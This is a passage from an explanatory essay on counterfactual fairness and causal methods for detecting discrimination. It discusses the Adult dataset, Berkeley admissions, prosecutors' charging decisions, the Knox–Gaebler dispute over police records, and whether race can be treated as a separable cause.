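Proposition 3 gives a test that can rule out the usual models. Fawkes and colleagues applied it to Adult, a standard benchmark with 48,842 people from a 1994 US census database. Women made up 33 percent of the dataset but about 51 percent of the population, so a woman's chance of inclusion was about 0.475 times a man's. The selection followed fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours, so a woman in the database who met them was certain to be included. Proposition 3 implies that, had she been a man, her chance of inclusion would have been 1/0.475, or about 2.1. A probability can't exceed 1, so none of the usual models can be correct for this dataset.

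The test treats the people in the census database as the whole population. It can provide evidence that ignorability fails, but passing it would not be evidence that ignorability holds.

What, then, does a predictor achieve if it is fair only according to such a model? Fawkes and colleagues prove that it satisfies demographic parity on the data:

S ⊥ A | R = 1

Under the model, the men's imagined female counterparts have the same distribution of features as the women in the data. A counterfactually fair predictor gives each man the same score as his counterpart, so men and women must receive the same distribution of scores.

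In the invented example, sex has no effect on test scores, so admitting every high scorer would be counterfactually fair. It would fill the 180 places with 100 men and 80 women. If the school instead used demographic parity to achieve counterfactual fairness, it would have to admit 60 percent of each sex, or 120 men and 60 women. Twenty high-scoring women would lose their places to men with lower scores.

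The argument does not show how large the errors usually are. Even slight selection breaks exact independence, but a slightly wrong model might still be useful. Fawkes and colleagues grant ignorability in the general population only for sex at birth, which is close to random, and they call even that an approximation. They don't grant it for race.

### Allowing for hidden causes

Modellers could drop the assumption of independent noise, but the data do not determine what dependence should replace it. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, therefore tried a range of strengths of dependence. They built a predictor that was fair if no hidden cause linked college grades to test scores. They then assumed that one did, and calculated how much the predictions would change, on average, if applicants' race were different. They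 did the same with a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, predicting health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation.

In both datasets, unfairness generally grew with the strength of the hidden cause but remained below that of two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not. This comparison offers limited reassurance because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the unfairness of the ordinary predictors by their distance from the supposedly fair predictor, not by how much their predictions would change with race. The hidden causes in their analysis also link the other variables to each other but not to race, so the analysis cannot address the problem that Fawkes and colleagues raise.

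*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) comes closer. It derives bounds on several causal measures of fairness under different kinds of hidden cause, and trains predictors with a worst-case guarantee. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025), these hidden causes affect the protected attribute itself. Selection creates much the same problem, since it makes the attribute and the unrecorded influences related within the data. As with sensitivity analysis for decisions, someone still has to judge how strong the relation could be.

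### Berkeley's graduate admissions

The University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44 percent of the 8,442 men and 35 percent of the 4,321 women who applied to its graduate school in 1973. In 1975, Peter Bickel and colleagues found no significant pattern of individual departments admitting men at higher rates than women. Women had applied more often than men to departments that were hard to get into.

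Whether that makes the admissions fair depends on the standard of fairness. Bhadane and colleagues show that attribute-based counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity here, so the overall gap would count as unfair even if every department treated men and women identically. Kusner and colleagues also describe a variant that allows some effects of the attribute and forbids others. Here, that variant could allow the effect of sex on the choice of department and forbid any direct effect on admission.

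The statistician William Kruskal objected that comparing men and women within departments can give a misleading picture of that direct effect. Department is a common effect of sex and other influences on people's choices, such as technical skill. Suppose only exceptionally skilled women apply to physics, while men of all skill levels apply. If the physics department then admits men and women at equal rates, it is probably holding the women to a higher standard.

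Bhadane and colleagues developed a test that allows for a hidden cause of this kind, provided that it is unrelated to sex. If sex has no direct effect on admission, then for every department d:

P(applies to d and is admitted | woman) + P(applies to d and is rejected | man) ≤ 1

The same must hold with the sexes swapped. Under ignorability, applicants' sex is unrelated to their hidden traits, so the applicants of each sex show what everyone would do if they were that sex. Without a direct effect, a person who would apply to physics either way would also get the same answer either way. So nobody can belong to both categories in the formula, and the two shares cannot add up to more than 1.

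Bhadane and colleagues applied the test to Berkeley's six largest departments. They found no violation in a million draws from the range of probabilities that fit the data. They conclude that fairness is "undecidable", because the data fit an explanation without discrimination but do not rule discrimination out.

The data had almost no chance of producing any other result. No department attracted more than about a third of either sex, so the two shares could not have added up to more than about two thirds. Even if a department had received 30 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women, then admitted all the men and rejected all the women, the sum would have been only 0.6. With no limit on the strength of the hidden cause, one can always suppose that all the men were qualified and none of the women were. An analysis that limited that strength would be more informative than either this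 test or Bickel's comparison.

### Changing what the decision-maker sees

Much of the difficulty comes from imagining a different attribute from birth. Fawkes and colleagues consider imagining the change at the moment of application instead. They point out that grades and test scores already exist by then, so a modeller should switch only the recorded sex. They see this as a reason to doubt that the usual models answer the question of what would happen after such a switch, though researchers who study discrimination by a particular official often want to ask that question.

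Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, study prosecutors who read a police report and decide whether to charge the person arrested. Here A is the person's race as the prosecutor perceives it, D = 1 if the prosecutor brings charges, and R = 1 if the police made an arrest, since only then does a case reach the prosecutor. D(a) is the decision the prosecutor would make on seeing race a. An experimenter could in principle change A by editing the report. Without an experiment, Gaebler and colleagues rely on a condition they call subset ignorability:

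D(a) ⊥ A | X, R = 1

Among arrested people with the same record, perceived race must be unrelated to the charging decisions the prosecutor would make if they perceived the person as one race or the other. If positivity also holds for perceived race, a researcher can compare charging rates between races among people with the same record, then average the differences over everyone arrested.

The condition does not require the arrests to have been fair. Suppose police arrest Black people on weaker evidence, and prosecutors charge 80 percent of strong cases and 30 percent of weak ones regardless of race:

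| | Strong cases | Weak cases | Charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 white arrestees | 80 | 20 | 64 + 6 = 70 |
| 100 Black arrestees | 40 | 60 | 32 + 18 = 50 |

A researcher who has the reports will find no difference among strong cases or among weak ones, and will correctly conclude that the prosecutors do not discriminate, whereas one who lacks them will think that prosecutors favour Black arrestees. Gaebler and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Their estimates were accurate when they used the report, however discriminatory the arrests were, but underestimated discrimination by prosecutors when they left it out.

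They then studied felony arrests in a large American county from 2013 to 2019. Prosecutors charged 51 percent of 14,686 Black arrestees and 50 percent of 11,232 white arrestees. After adjustment for the recorded details of the case, the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black arrestees than for white arrestees, with a confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Men were 2.5 percentage points more likely to be charged than similar women.

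The records lacked some information that prosecutors use, such as forensic evidence. An unrecorded factor as influential as criminal history could not have reversed either result, but one as influential as the alleged offence could have reversed the result for race. In the most extreme case Gaebler and colleagues considered, with a factor as influential as everything on record except the offence, the effect of race could have exceeded 13 points. They interpret the results as evidence that race and gender had limited effects. That is reasonable if the records are nearly complete, but the estimate for race is so close to zero that we can learn little from its sign.

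Fair charging decisions can also pass on unfairness from earlier stages. If an officer exaggerates a report because the suspect is Black, the method treats the exaggeration as part of the case rather than as discrimination by the prosecutor. In the same county, prosecutors charged Black and white people arrested for drug possession at nearly identical rates. Yet 62 percent of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of residents.

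### The dispute over police records

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, are much more pessimistic about studies of this kind. Police databases omit people officers see but don't stop, so if race affects who gets stopped, the white and minority civilians in the records differ in more than race.

Suppose officers see 100 white and 100 minority civilians, 20 of each in serious situations and 80 in minor ones. They stop everyone in a serious situation, but in minor ones they stop only minorities:

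| | White | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in serious situations | 20 | 20 |
| Of these, officers use force in | 8 | 10 |
| Stops in minor situations | 0 | 80 |
| Of these, officers use force in | 0 | 8 |
| Share of stops with force | 40% | 18% |

Officers used force against 18 minority civilians and 8 white ones in the same mix of situations, but they appear gentler with minorities in the records.

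Knox and colleagues reanalysed New York police stops from 2003 to 2013. The conventional method implied that racial bias had led officers to handcuff about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians. Their corrected estimate was about 56,000. The correction also raised the estimated share of uses of force against these groups that were discriminatory from 10 to 39 percent.

The correction requires the share of minority stops that would not have happened if the civilians had been white. Knox and colleagues took this share from other research because it cannot be calculated from the records. *Corrigendum* (2026) explains that a coding error in one table set the share for Black civilians at 35 percent instead of the intended 32 percent, and that fixing it changed the published figures slightly. Knox and colleagues' correction also assumes that race is ignorable among everyone the officers see, given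 the time, place and other recorded circumstances. They aim to show that serious bias remains even if this assumption is true, and they do not defend the assumption itself.

Gaebler and colleagues reply that the problem is better understood as missing variables. In the example, a researcher who knew which situations were serious could compare only the serious stops, and would find force in 50 percent of minority stops and 40 percent of white ones. They also prove that the conditions Knox and colleagues list are sufficient but not necessary to estimate this kind of effect, since subset ignorability is enough.

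The two sides partly measure different things. Comparing serious stops shows how officers treat people they have already stopped. It leaves out the eight minority civilians who experienced force in minor situations and would not have been stopped had they been white. Knox and colleagues want to count those eight, but no analysis of stops alone can do so without further assumptions.

The two papers also differ about what the records contain. A prosecutor works mainly from a file, which a researcher may be able to get. A police officer decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force, often guided by a suspicion that nobody records. If officers need more suspicion to stop a white person, then race and suspicion are related among the people they stop, and subset ignorability fails. Gaebler and colleagues concede that use of force by a single officer is a hard case, because it is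 difficult to imagine the officer's perception of race changing halfway through an encounter. Their method is therefore convincing for prosecutors with good files, but Knox and colleagues' warning applies to most studies of force based on police records.

### Whether race can be a separate cause

Both methods assume that one can change a person's race while holding other things fixed. American courts have described discrimination this way too. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (Zhang, Ying and Miao, 2026) quotes a 1996 appeals court ruling on employment, in which the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

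Critics including the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu doubt that it makes sense to imagine changing a person's race while keeping everything else the same. Many social scientists regard race as a social category that is inseparable from a history of unequal resources and opportunities. On that view, imagining a Black applicant as white means imagining a different family history, neighbourhood and set of opportunities, and it is unclear what would stay the same. Fawkes and colleagues draw on these critics' work to explain why they left race out of their own analysis.

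Ignorability still fails if race is defined more narrowly, for example as ancestry. Family wealth and neighbourhood are then related to race at birth without being caused by it, so we can't use the white people in a dataset to infer what the Black people would have been like had they been white. Kusner and colleagues suggest that if race is protected, the mother's race should be protected too, but the mother's race is also related to the wealth and neighbourhood of the family she was born into.

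In 2016, the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow offered a partial solution by describing race as a "bundle of sticks". A researcher can study one component at a time, such as a name, a dialect or a skin tone, and some of these are easy to change. Gaebler and colleagues take this approach with perceived race. In related experiments, one team hid suspects' race from prosecutors in real cases, and another varied it in invented ones. Neither team found much evidence of bias in charging.

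Knox and colleagues instead treat the whole bundle as the cause. They imagine that a civilian of another race had been in the same encounter, at the same place and time, and had behaved the same way. This avoids asking what a particular person would have been like if they were of another race, but it makes the result depend on what the researcher includes in the bundle. If an officer reacts to a man's dialect, Knox and colleagues can count the reaction as an effect of race, whereas a study that changed only the word "Black" in a written report would not detect it.

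These replies are good enough for detecting discrimination at a particular decision, their intended purpose, but not for the more ambitious standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed. An applicant's grades may reflect years of unequal schooling, and changing the race on the application form does not change those grades.
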